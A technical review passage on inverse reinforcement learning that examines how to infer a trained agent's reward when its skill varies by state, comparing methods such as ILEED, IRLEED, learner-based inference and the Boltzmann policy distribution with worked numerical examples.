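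Each evening the cyclist passes junction A, which she knows well, and junction B, which she does not. A wrong turn costs her 2 points at A and 4 at B. With β = 1 at A and 0.25 at B, she chooses correctly on 88% of evenings at A and 73% at B. An observer who assumes β = 1 at both infers costs of 2 and 1. The inferred reward still favours the correct turn at both junctions, but it ranks the two mistakes in the wrong order. If she could get only one turn right, following the inferred reward would lead her to choose A, although a mistake at B costs her twice as much.

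The same error appears in any problem. The first section wrote an agent's competence gap as the sum of what each choice throws away. Under the reward inferred with β = 1, the loss from following a policy π becomes

E[ Σ_t γ^t β(s_t) ( V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t) ) ],

so each mistake counts β(s) times its true cost. An agent with low β(s) in rarely visited states appears to care little about what happens there. Anyone who used the inferred reward to train a new agent might not notice at first, because the best policy is still the right one. The error would appear when the new agent had to trade a loss in a common state against a loss in a rare one.

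The guarantee about optimal policies is also limited. If the inferred reward makes the agent's most likely action optimal in every state, then the optimal policy is the agent's own policy with the randomness removed. An observer could get it by copying the agent's most frequent action in each state, without inferring a reward. The guarantee fails when the environment changes, which is when a reward would be more useful than a copy. In *Partial Identifiability*, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour in one environment is not enough to guarantee the right optimal policies under different dynamics or a different discount factor, even when the observer's model of the agent is correct.

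### Networks whose most likely action is wrong

The trained networks in the earlier sections often fail even the weaker test. Its second condition must hold in every state, and the Amidar agent violated it by standing still on boards where moving would have earned far more. In the five-action example, 89% of the networks favour a worthless action, so a Boltzmann observer infers a reward under which that action is optimal. Within the same environment, this error affects only the states where the agent's most likely action is wrong, because the observer treats the agent's most likely action as optimal in every state.

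A network that always takes the action with the highest estimated value also fails the first condition, since it never takes the others. Skalse and Abate expect this to matter less, because a sensible algorithm would treat the missing actions as merely very unlikely. But without variation in the choices, the observer cannot estimate log-odds or compare their ratios, so the information about gaps is lost and having three or more actions no longer helps.

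Letting β(s) vary by state still cannot account for a policy whose most likely action is a mistake, because every positive β(s) makes the best action the most likely one. Worse, an observer who estimates β(s) from behaviour will tend to set it high where skill is low, because a network that repeats a mistake on every visit looks very reliable. If the network takes the same action 50 times out of 50, the best-fitting product of β(s) and the value gap between actions is infinite, so the observer concludes that the agent is highly skilled, has a great deal at stake, or both.

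A negative β(s) would fit the behaviour, as in the five-action example. But once the observer allows negative coefficients, they can no longer identify the order of the actions by value. A cyclist who takes the canal path on 88% of evenings might prefer it, or might dislike it and usually choose badly. With two actions per state, the observer can then learn only whether the actions differ in value. The observer must therefore either exclude repeated mistakes or lose the ranking of actions that made the model useful.

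Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a more general result, which Skalse and Abate (2024) summarise in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. An observer who tries to learn both an agent's reward and its planner, meaning its way of pursuing that reward, from the same behaviour will always find degenerate answers, even with a preference for simple explanations. A perfect planner with a reward for doing whatever the agent does explains any policy. So does a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero. Reversing the sign of the reward and replacing the planner with one that seeks the lowest reward also leaves the policy unchanged. A preference for simplicity does not rule these pairs out, because their descriptions are barely longer than a description of the policy itself.

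Requiring β(s) to be positive rules out the reversed planner, and requiring the Boltzmann form rules out many others. The agent's behaviour cannot confirm either assumption, but for a trained network the observer may have other evidence, such as the training code or the behaviour of networks trained on known rewards. The observer could first learn a planner from agents whose rewards are known and then apply it to the agent in question. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in two steps and, as Skalse and Abate report, found significant practical difficulties.

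### Small errors in the policy and the environment

A small error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that for any continuous model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with very little at stake acts almost at random, and so does one with the opposite preferences, so their policies are nearly identical.

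This result describes the worst case, but an observer gets closer to it when the policy's skill is low. Suppose the true gap in a state is 1 point and the observer knows β(s) and sees 100 visits. At β = 2, the standard error of the inferred gap is about 0.15 points. At β = 0.1, it is about 2 points, so the observer may easily infer the wrong preference. States that training rarely reached may also be rare during observation, which makes the estimate even worse.

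Errors about the environment can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics is unsafe for some rewards if, as is usual, the model's predictions don't change when the reward changes in ways that leave policy rankings the same. They add that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of these failures. For a trained network, the discount factor is usually on record, so the dynamics are the greater concern. In Pong, the deep Q-network had learned that the opponent's paddle follows the ball. An observer who calculates Q* for the altered game, where the paddle stops, is using different dynamics from those the network learned, and adjusting β(s) would not correct the mismatch.

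### What a wrong β costs in experiments

A wrong single β preserves the ranking of policies, but the harm it does in practice depends on whether the observer can rescale the reward. Chan and colleagues used small random problems in which the reward consisted of three numbers, each with four possible values. An observer with the wrong β may need a rescaled reward that is not among these 64 candidates.

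Suppose the true gaps at two junctions are 1 and 2 points and the cyclist has β = 2, so the log-odds are 2 and 4. An observer who assumes β = 1 needs gaps of 2 and 4 to match them. If every candidate reward function has gaps of 1 or 2, the best fit is 2 and 2, and the observer concludes that both junctions matter equally. A prior that favours moderate rewards has a similar but milder effect.

Chan and colleagues scored an observer by how much probability it gave to the exact true reward, so a reward that was correct except for its scale counted as an error. Their comparison of Boltzmann and biased agents fixed the observer's coefficient, β, at 10. The large losses they found come from assuming the wrong kind of agent, and don't measure how much loss a wrong β alone would cause.

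One of the paper's examples shows why changing β would not be enough. On a small grid, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one. With a lower β, the observer would be less confident in this conclusion but would still have no reason to expect the agent to choose the nearby reward.

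Reward inference improved more when the observer knew roughly what kind of mistake the agent makes. Chan and colleagues tested two types of short-sighted agent, one that plans only a few steps ahead and one that discounts the future too steeply. An observer who mistook either type for the other still inferred the reward better than one who assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational. The equivalent for a trained network would be a rough model of which values its training left too high or too low.

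When the Boltzmann model is right, reward inference can produce well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. Bajgar and colleagues tested their method on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with simulated experts who acted at β = 2. Each inference used five demonstrations of five steps, which cover at most 25 squares. The method's 90% intervals contained the true reward on 90% of the squares, compared with 89% for a computationally intensive sampling method used as a reference. Much of the uncertainty remained on squares far from the demonstrations, where the inferred distribution often included negative rewards.

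Setting β(s) to zero where a network is known to be unskilled would leave the reward there uncertain, as would giving its choices zero weight. The observer would then rely on the prior and on what nearby states imply through the dynamics. This avoids mistaking a repeated error for a preference, but only if the observer learns where the network is unskilled from something other than its choices. One possible source is the number of times the network visited each state in training, and a later section examines models that tie β(s) to this number.

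## Estimating skill by state from several demonstrators

An agent may choose erratically in a state because it lacks skill there or because little is at stake. If a second agent with the same goal chooses reliably in that state, this suggests that the first lacks skill. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) built ILEED on this comparison in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. From recordings that identify the demonstrator, ILEED learns how skilled each demonstrator is in each state, together with one policy that all of them approximate. ILEED doesn't infer a reward, but an observer could infer one from the learned policy, which should make fewer mistakes than the demonstrators.

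### How ILEED sets each skill level

ILEED describes each state s by a short list of numbers, f(s), for how much each of several skills matters there. Each demonstrator i has a list of the same length, ω_i, for how good they are at each skill. Nobody names the skills in advance, and the program learns both lists from the recordings. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products to get a score f(s)·ω_i, and turns the score into a skill level between 0 and 1:

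ρ_i(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(s)·ω_i)).

The better a demonstrator's strengths match what the state requires, the higher the level. With probability ρ_i(s) the demonstrator follows the shared policy π*, and otherwise picks one of the m actions at random:

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/m.

For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, low skill instead widens the spread of actions around those of the shared policy. Training adjusts the shared policy and both sets of lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every ρ_i(s) were 1, this would be ordinary imitation, which copies all demonstrators equally.

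Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states, whose lists are (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), and two demonstrators. In the third state, the shared policy takes the three actions 10%, 10% and 80% of the time, and demonstrator B follows it exactly. Demonstrator A has the list (50, −1.79), which gives a skill close to 1 in the first two states but only 1/7 in the third, so A takes the actions there 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Ordinary imitation averages the two demonstrators and learns 20%, 20% and 60%, while ILEED recovers the shared policy's 10%, 10% and 80%.

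Comparing demonstrators in one state fixes only the ratio of their skills. B's 10%, 10% and 80% could also come from a demonstrator with skill 0.7 whose ideal is to take the third action every time, and A's skill would then be 0.1. In the example, the other states rule this out. The middle state's list is the sum of the other two, so B's score there must be the sum of B's scores in the other two states. B has skill 1/7 in the first state, so a skill of 0.7 in the third would imply 0.28 in the middle one. But B never takes the first action in the middle state, which requires a skill of 1. Beliaev and colleagues prove that such links between states can determine the shared policy uniquely if the observer already knows the correct lists f(s). In practice, ILEED has to learn these lists from the same recordings.

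### Three experiments with one skill level per demonstrator

The first experiment used four worlds from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. For each world, the researchers trained one network with PPO and turned it into ten demonstrators by replacing different shares of its actions with random ones. The table gives the average reward in a world with moving obstacles, where the original network scored 0.95. GAIL is an imitation method that trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the recordings.

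| How often the ten demonstrators follow the network | Ordinary imitation | GAIL | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 99% of the time, nine 1% | 0.18 | −0.82 | 0.91 |
| Five 99%, five 1% | 0.66 | −0.77 | 0.94 |
| All ten 99% | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0.94 |
| Evenly spread from 5% to 95% | 0.80 | −0.84 | 0.90 |

In two easier worlds, ordinary imitation usually did as well as ILEED. In the third row of the table, ILEED gained a lot even though the ten demonstrators were equally skilled, so some of its advantage must come from something other than telling good demonstrators from bad ones.

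The second experiment supports the same conclusion. Six people had each steered a robot arm 50 times to put a square nut on a rod, and the makers of the dataset had rated two of them as better, two as okay and two as worse. Averaged over seven combinations of these groups, ILEED succeeded on 66.4% of attempts, compared with 61.6% for imitation using a network with memory. ILEED's gain was about 7 or 8 percentage points when both people had the same rating and 3 or 4 when the recordings mixed two ratings, and there was no gain with all six people. If the gain came from discounting the worse people's recordings, one would expect it to be larger when the ratings were mixed, though each figure averages only three runs.

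For the third experiment, Beliaev and colleagues took king-and-pawn endgames from the chess website Lichess and sorted the players into five groups by rating. Without access to the ratings, ILEED estimated average skills of 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.9328 and 0.9329, which ranked the groups correctly. The policy it learned was poor, losing 3.3 pawns' worth of advantage per move according to a chess engine, but ordinary imitation did worse, losing 4.0.

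In all three experiments, each demonstrator had the same skill level in every state. Beliaev and colleagues report that letting skill vary by state did not improve performance.

### A fourth experiment, with different strengths

Estimating skill by state mattered only when the researchers gave the demonstrators different strengths. They placed three grid worlds in succession: one with a locked door, one with lava and one empty. Each of three demonstrators always followed the trained network in one world, but in the other two sometimes followed it and otherwise acted at random. The table shows the average reward, including for two reduced versions of ILEED.

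| How often demonstrators follow the network in their weak worlds | Full ILEED | One skill level per demonstrator | Skill by state, identities hidden | Ordinary imitation | Best demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

In the first row, ILEED combined the three specialists into a policy better than any of them, and it needed both the states and the demonstrators' identities to do so. The test suited the method well because states from three different worlds are easy to tell apart and the demonstrators' mistakes were random in exactly the way the model assumes. Beliaev and colleagues did not compare the estimated skill in each state with the true skill, so the result is stronger evidence that the learned policy is good than that the skill estimates are accurate.

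### Inferring a reward along with the skill

Other researchers had already inferred skill and reward together. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, assumed that each demonstrator picks an action from the optimal policy but may carry out a noisy version of it, and estimated this noise along with the reward. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, simulated people steering a robot through zones that it should prefer or avoid, and gave each person one skill level. When the observer assumed a wrong skill level, the inferred preferences led to about 100 times more regret (lost value under the true preferences) than when it inferred skill and preferences together. The wrong level always came from a different skill group. The candidate preferences all had the same total weight, so the observer could not compensate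 for the wrong level by rescaling the reward.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator a rationality coefficient β_i and an error ε_i in the reward that the demonstrator perceives. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i acts according to

π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s,a)),

where Q_i is the action value under the reward r + ε_i, with a bonus for randomness. The program adjusts the shared reward r to match what all the demonstrators do, giving more weight to those with a high β_i, and adjusts each ε_i to match what that demonstrator does. It lowers β_i when its model of the demonstrator earns more of the perceived reward than the recordings do.

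The recordings depend on r and ε_i only through their sum, so the program could fit them perfectly with a shared reward of zero and a separate reward for each demonstrator. The neural-network version discourages this by penalising large ε_i. If every β_i is fixed and the recordings determine each perceived reward, a squared penalty is smallest when the shared reward is the average of the perceived rewards. Errors that differ between demonstrators cancel in this average, but an error they all share becomes part of the inferred reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

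The IRLEED paper examines the recovered reward only in a small grid world, using five simulated demonstrators with 40 runs each. In the plotted case, the demonstrators went to one corner too often. Standard maximum-entropy inference, which treats all the recordings as the work of one expert, overrated that corner, while IRLEED removed this bias. Across 121 combinations of randomness and reward error, policies trained on IRLEED's reward earned 30.3% more on average. The gain was largest when the demonstrators had large reward errors but chose consistently.

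The other experiments measured only how well the learned policy performed. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, Beliaev and Pedarsani made three demonstrators from one trained value network. To produce errors, they added the output of a different untrained network to each demonstrator's values. The table gives the learned policy's return as a multiple of the best demonstrator's. All methods learned from recordings alone. IQ-Learn is the reward-inference method they built IRLEED on.

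| Demonstrators' values | Demonstrators' choices | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With errors | Partly random | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| With errors | Always the highest value | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Without errors | Partly random | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Without errors | Always the highest value | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The demonstrators in the second row most resemble a set of trained networks, since they repeat their mistakes each time they visit a state. IRLEED outperformed the best of these demonstrators, while ILEED, which treats mistakes as random, did worse than that demonstrator. In CartPole, an easier balancing task, the two methods tied in this condition. IRLEED also did best in two Atari games when the recordings combined a trained agent's play with human play. In Space Invaders, it scored 910, compared with 802 for ILEED and 755 for IQ-Learn.

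IRLEED only partly accounts for uneven skill across states, because each demonstrator has one β_i for all states. The error ε_i can vary by state, and it can make a wrong action the most likely one, which no positive β(s) can do. But ε_i is an error in the reward, so it also affects behaviour in other states. A demonstrator who overrates a place will travel towards it, but incompetence in a place does not by itself lead a network there. For Lunar Lander, Beliaev and Pedarsani avoided this problem by adding ε_i directly to the action values, which makes it close to a value-estimation error. The method does not connect the size of ε_i to training coverage, so it cannot flag states missing from the recordings.

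### Trained networks as demonstrators

An observer who wants to infer a network's goal could train several more networks in the same way, from different random starting weights, and treat them all as demonstrators. Copies of one network saved at different stages of training could also be used. In either case, the demonstrators would have trained on the same reward but might perform poorly in different states.

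A limited search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that used separately seeded networks in this way. Beliaev and Pedarsani did something similar with three networks that had learned to control the one-legged hopper by imitation. The networks were trained for a million, 50,000 and 1,000 steps, and earned returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216 respectively. IRLEED learned a better policy than IQ-Learn from the combined recordings, but both did worse than when they learned from the best network alone.

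In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) made six demonstrators by mixing state-action pairs recorded from two saved copies of an SAC network, one from early in training and one from the end, in different proportions. They then trained a classifier to predict which demonstrator a pair came from. If one demonstrator draws 90% of its pairs from the finished network and another draws 10%, a pair that only the finished network would produce is nine times as likely to come from the first demonstrator. The classifier can therefore separate the pairs into two groups without access to the reward, but its output doesn't show which group is the good one, so an expert has to label at least one pair.

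When the finished network's share ranged from 10% to 90%, Pan and colleagues estimated the shares almost perfectly. When it ranged only from 5% to 15%, their estimates for the two-legged walker were between 18% and 29%. On the four-legged ant, with the wider range of shares, their method scored about 6,085 points, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for ordinary imitation. They attribute ILEED's result partly to its assumption that demonstrators cover the states evenly. The comparison favours their method, which could practise in the simulator while ILEED learned only from recordings. Because all six demonstrators drew on the same two copies, the experiment does not show what happens when each demonstrator has different weak states. Their method also learns a score for how expert a pair looks, which is not the reward the networks were trained on.

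Separately seeded networks would be most useful in states that all of them visit and most have mastered. Suppose three networks reach a state with five actions, and two of them always take one action while the third always takes another. Treating the third network as random gives each set of three choices a probability of 1 × 1 × 1/5, or 0.2. Treating all three as skilled, with a shared policy that varies between the two actions, gives at most 0.15. If ILEED could set the skills in that state freely, it would therefore treat the third network as random. With only two networks that disagree, it would treat both as skilled, since this gives a probability of 0.25 rather than 0.2.

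Such comparisons can be hard to get. The walking robots' usual states hardly overlapped, so recordings of ordinary runs would show only one demonstrator in each posture. An observer with access to the networks could instead start all of them from the same states, as in the handover experiment. But two competent agents may still choose different movements because each is returning to its own posture. ILEED would then learn a policy that mixes two ways of balancing and might fall.

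The method fails when the networks share a weakness. Different versions of KataGo all lost rings, so most of them would agree on the mistake. The same problem appears in ILEED's grid world with the locked door, where the original network had no memory and got stuck in certain states. All ten demonstrators were noisy copies of that network, so they could show a better choice there only by accident. Replacing 10% of the network's actions with random ones raised its reward from 0.87 to 0.90. ILEED would still rate the noisier copy as less skilled, because it measures skill by agreement with the shared policy, even when that policy is poor.

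Even independent errors can mislead the observer in the same direction. In the earlier example of five actions, only 11% of networks choose the best action, while 22% choose each of the four worthless ones. With a thousand such networks and freely chosen skills, the most likely shared policy under ILEED's model contains only worthless actions, and the networks that choose correctly count as unskilled. Averaging the networks' value estimates would work much better. Their errors had a standard deviation of 5, which averaging over 100 networks would reduce to 0.5, small enough to reveal the true gap of 1 point. Averaging would not help if training had pushed all the estimates up or down together, as pessimistic methods do.

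Saved copies of one network share most of their training history, so they are more likely than separate networks to have the same gaps in skill. They can still differ in useful ways. Earlier copies of the Amidar agent did slightly better in unfamiliar states than the finished one, and the largest Oware network judged openings better early in training than later. An observer should not assume that a later copy is more skilled in every state.

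Networks trained on the same reward may also have learned different goals. If seven out of ten head for one object and three for another, ILEED would treat the three as unskilled near the objects, and IRLEED would attribute the difference to their ε_i. An observer could check whether the three make similar errors, which would suggest a common goal, though the same gap in their training could also cause similar errors.

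## Learners whose errors shrink with each visit

A training program can count how often the agent visits each state. If the agent's value errors shrink at a known rate as visits accumulate, an observer with these counts can estimate the agent's skill in each state, β(s), without comparing it with other demonstrators. The counts would then provide most of the information about β(s) that the agent's choices do not. But after training, the network repeats its errors however long the observer watches, and knowing β(s) does not solve that problem.

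### Watching an agent learn

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about the reward of an agent that is still learning. One example is a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees the agent's states and actions but not its rewards, and guesses the true action values after every step.

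In one of their models, the agent keeps an estimate Q̂_t(s,a) of each action value and applies the Boltzmann formula to these estimates, with the same β in every state. The estimates improve with practice. For each state s, the errors over all visits up to step T satisfy

Σ_{visits to s} max_a |Q̂_t(s,a) − Q*(s,a)| ≤ f(N_T(s)),

where N_T(s) is the number of visits and f grows no faster than N^α for some α below 1. If f(N) = 5√N, for example, the errors over 100 visits add up to at most 50 points, an average of half a point. Over 10,000 visits they add up to at most 500 points, an average of 0.05. Each state has its own count, so the agent can be accurate in states it visits often and far off in the rest.

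The paper's other model, the no-regret learner, assumes less. The agent can make any mistakes as long as its average loss per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues score the observer's guesses in three ways. The most lenient measure is the reward lost by following the best policy for the guessed values. A stricter one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ, between the Boltzmann policies for the guessed and true values. The strictest is the largest error in any action's value. In the table, a guarantee means that the measure's total over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average per step tends to zero.

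| Measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner with shrinking errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost by following the guess | Guarantee | Conjecture |
| KL divergence between policies | Impossible | Conjecture |
| Largest value error | Impossible | Guarantee |

When there are several states, the KL and value-error measures weight each state by √(N_{t−1}(s)/(t−1)), the square root of the share of steps the agent has spent there. A state that took up 1% of the steps has a weight of 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider this fair because the observer has little data about rare states. But an observer can then score well while being badly wrong about the reward in rare states, where a network's errors are likely to mislead the observer.

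The impossibility results follow from a simple case in which an agent takes the same action at every step. This is optimal whether only that action earns a reward or all actions earn the same reward. A no-regret learner may behave this way from the start, so the observer cannot tell the two rewards apart, and any guess is far from at least one of them. The observer can still keep the lost reward low by guessing that the agent's latest action is the best one, which amounts to copying the agent, including its mistakes. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most one point more than the agent's.

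For the Boltzmann learner, the proof uses what the paper calls the averaging strategy. The observer waits until the agent has taken every action in a state at least once, then chooses values that reproduce the observed frequencies:

Q_t(s,a) = (1/β) log [N(s,a)/N(s)] + a constant for the state.

The constant fixes the sum of the values in each state, which choices cannot reveal. Early choices count as much as recent ones, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. With probability 1 − ε, the error in a state is at most

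(2/(βκ)) √(2L/N(s)) + (1/κ) f(N(s))/N(s).

Here κ is the lowest probability of any action in the state, under either the observed frequencies or the true Boltzmann policy. L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the number of steps. The term with L bounds the observer's error about the agent's estimates, and the term with f bounds the agent's error about the true values.

Suppose there is one state with two actions whose true values differ by 1 point, with β = 1 and f(N) = √N. At 95% confidence, the error bound is about 3.5 points after 100 visits and 0.43 after 10,000. If the two values sum to zero, they are 0.5 and −0.5, so only the bound after 10,000 visits is small enough to guarantee, at that confidence, that the observer can tell which action is better. Most of the bound comes from a worst-case allowance for the observer's sampling error. Sampling would typically put the estimated gap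 off by only about 0.2 points after 100 visits. The bound also loosens as the agent's choices improve. With a gap of 5 points, κ is 40 times smaller because the agent hardly ever takes the worse action.

The two conjectures concern how fast the errors shrink. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a guarantee on the KL divergence would also limit the lost reward. With one state, the guarantee on value errors already gives a similar limit, because an observer whose values are all within e of the truth loses at most 2e per choice by following them. The paper's results are all mathematical, so they do not show whether real learners' errors shrink this way.

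### After training has stopped

Each visit to a state informs the observer, but it improves the agent only during training. If the network's values in a state are off by half a point when training stops, they stay that far off on every later visit. The accumulated error then grows in proportion to the number of visits, which breaks the assumption that errors shrink with each visit. The averaging strategy still converges, but to the network's estimates instead of the true values.

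*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) describes the same limit for bandit problems, which have a single state and an unknown average reward for each action. Without additional information, the learner's actions reveal only its beliefs about the rewards, and those beliefs may be biased.

The assumption poses a further problem for finished networks because it limits the running total of errors, not the latest error. With f(N) = √N, an agent could be exactly right on 9,999 visits and off by 100 points on the next. This would hardly matter if learning continued, but if training stopped at that moment, the network would keep the error permanently. The large Oware networks' judgement of openings first improved and then got worse, which suggests that when training stops can matter in practice.

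### Inferring the reward from changes in behaviour

An observer with copies of the agent from different stages of training can learn from how its behaviour changed. In Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, the learner improves by evaluating its current policy π₁ and then choosing a new policy that favours actions with higher values:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q^{π₁}(s,a)/α).

The constant α plays the role of 1/β, and the values include a bonus for randomness. Jacq and colleagues proved that an observer who knows α, the dynamics and both exact policies can calculate the reward, up to changes that leave the optimal policy the same. This holds even if the learner performs poorly. On a small grid, the learner's successive policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, while a policy optimised for the inferred reward scored 5.68, the maximum.

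The observer did less well with 1,000 recorded state-action pairs per policy and the wrong α. Its policy outscored the learner's best policy, 4.68 to 4.18, when the learner followed the assumed rule, but scored lower, 3.65 to 3.99, when the learner used Q-learning.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that each update moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction that most increases the expected return J:

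θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t ∇J(θ_t),

where α_t is now the step size. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the gradient is linear in the weights. The observer can therefore find the weights that best predict the observed updates by least squares. On a grid with five kinds of square, the method recovered the weights from four different learners, including one that used Q-learning. The 2019 method did not recover them from a learner that followed the gradient.

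In a test with the one-legged hopper, a new agent learned well from the reward inferred by the gradient method but not from the one inferred by the 2019 method. The gradient method had an easier task, however, because it only had to find the relative weights of forward movement and effort, while the 2019 method had to learn a neural-network reward.

The two methods would lead to different conclusions about an unpractised state. Suppose a policy begins by choosing at random and its behaviour in one state never changes. The update rule in the 2019 paper assumes that the learner evaluates its policy correctly everywhere, so the observer would conclude that nothing is at stake in that state. The gradient is an average over the states that the policy visits, so it predicts little change in a rare state even if the stakes there are high. Under the gradient method, the lack of change is therefore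 only weak evidence that nothing is at stake.

Neither method works on a finished network without a record of its training. As Ramponi and colleagues point out, the gradient also vanishes once the learner is optimal, so later copies add no information.

### A rationality coefficient from visit counts

An observer who has only a finished network and its visit counts can derive a formula for β(s) by assuming that each of the n(s) training visits gives an independent, unbiased sample of the difference in value between two actions, with standard deviation σ. If the network's estimate is the average of these samples, its error has standard deviation σ/√n(s).

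Let d be the true gap, and suppose the error is normally distributed. The network then prefers the better action with probability Φ(d√n(s)/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The curve 1/(1 + exp(−1.7x)) stays within one percentage point of Φ(x), so

P(network prefers the better action) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7 d√n(s)/σ)).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two actions, with

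β(s) ≈ 1.7 √n(s)/σ.

The observer previously had a separate unknown β(s) for every state, but now the only unknown is σ. The observer can therefore infer every gap from choices up to one common factor, as when a single β applies everywhere. The rate matches the assumption about accumulated error when f(N) is proportional to √N, because the average error is then proportional to 1/√N.

Using the formula can reverse a conclusion about the reward. Suppose 88% of cyclists learn the correct turn at junction A and 73% learn it at junction B. The log-odds are about 2 and 1, so an observer who assumes equal skill at both junctions infers that a mistake loses twice as much reward at A as at B. But if each cyclist practised 400 times at A and 25 times at B, β is four times as high at A, and the observer should infer that a mistake loses twice as much reward at B as at A.

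The probabilities in this derivation describe many separately trained agents. They do not describe repeated choices by one finished network.

### One mistake, repeated fifty times

If σ = 5, n(s) = 25 and the true gap is 1 point, the error has a standard deviation of 5/√25 = 1, so a trained network prefers the wrong action with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. Under a reward that reverses the gap, a network would prefer that wrong action with probability 84%. For an observer comparing the two rewards, seeing the wrong choice once therefore favours the reversed reward by 0.84/0.16, or 5.3 to 1.

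The network then makes the same choice on 49 more visits. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, these later choices were certain to match the first, whichever reward is true. All fifty choices together therefore still favour the wrong reward by only 5.3 to 1. An observer who treats them as independent raises the ratio to the fiftieth power and gets about 10^36 to 1. If other evidence had favoured the true reward by 10 to 1, the correct calculation would leave the true reward ahead by almost 2 to 1.

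Both calculations use the same count and essentially the same β(s), so the observer needs to know which errors the agent repeats, in addition to having a correct estimate of its skill. For a network that always acts the same way in a given state, the simplest correction is to count each state once.

Some networks draw their actions from fixed probabilities. Their choices vary, but the underlying error ε in the gap does not. The observer should average over the possible errors:

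P(choices | d) = ∫ p(ε) Π_i π(a_i | d + ε) dε,

where p(ε) is the normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√n(s). Suppose a network applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to its own estimates and takes the worse action on 37 of 50 visits. An observer who ignores the fixed error finds that this favours the reversed reward by e^24, or 26 billion to 1. The integral gives about 7 to 1.

Observing other networks is much more informative than observing further visits by the same one. If ten separately trained networks make independent errors, and eight prefer the better action while two prefer the worse one, the evidence favours the true reward by 5.3^6, or about 22,000 to 1.

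### A probability for each policy

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, account for repeated mistakes by giving probabilities to whole policies. Their model describes people, but the idea also applies to a trained network. The person has one policy π throughout, and its prior probability is

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. The observer updates this distribution with Bayes' rule after each action, so an early choice changes the prediction for later ones.

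In one example, a commuter has three routes worth 4, 5 and 1 points, and she takes the one worth 4 for four days. The observer knows the rewards, so the ordinary Boltzmann model still gives the best route a 72% probability on the fifth day. The policy distribution instead gives a 73% probability to the route she has been taking.

This model limits how much a repeated action can count as evidence about the reward. For example, suppose that in a single state, always taking the better action earns one point more in total than always taking the worse one. However many times the person repeats the worse action, the evidence favours the reversed reward by at most e^β to 1, provided that the prior treats the two actions alike apart from their return. The ordinary model multiplies the odds by e^β with each repetition. At β = 1.7, the limit is 5.5 to 1, close to the 5.3 in the calculation with a fixed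 error.

The policy distribution also allows for more mistakes in rare states without using training counts. If two policies differ in only one state, the difference in their returns is roughly the gap in that state multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to it. The state's effective coefficient is therefore β times that number. In a state that the policy never reaches from its usual start, every action is equally likely, and the observer learns nothing about the reward from the agent's behaviour there. The observer would no longer treat the Amidar agent's standing still on altered boards as evidence against the true reward. The observer also wouldn't treat the walking robots' recoveries from unfamiliar postures as evidence for it, unless the observer included such postures among the usual starting states.

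Visits here are those made by the policy itself, not those made during training. An agent may have practised a state thousands of times early in training and then stopped going there, and the policy distribution does not include that practice.

The space of possible policies is too large to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated it with a neural network. The network's inputs are the current state and a list of random numbers that stays fixed during an episode, and each list produces a different policy. They trained the network to produce varied policies with high expected return. To predict a person's next action, they sampled 50,000 policies, recorded one episode with each, and trained a second network to predict each action from the current state and the earlier states and actions.

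On recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked in three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted actions no better than random guessing. Although the policy distribution adapted to each player from an episode of about three minutes, it did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's recordings in the same kitchens.

Part of this success comes from players doing nothing on most steps. A version without information about the reward looked almost as accurate, because it had learned to predict standing still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those steps, that version did poorly and the ordinary Boltzmann model improved, but the policy distribution still predicted better than either.

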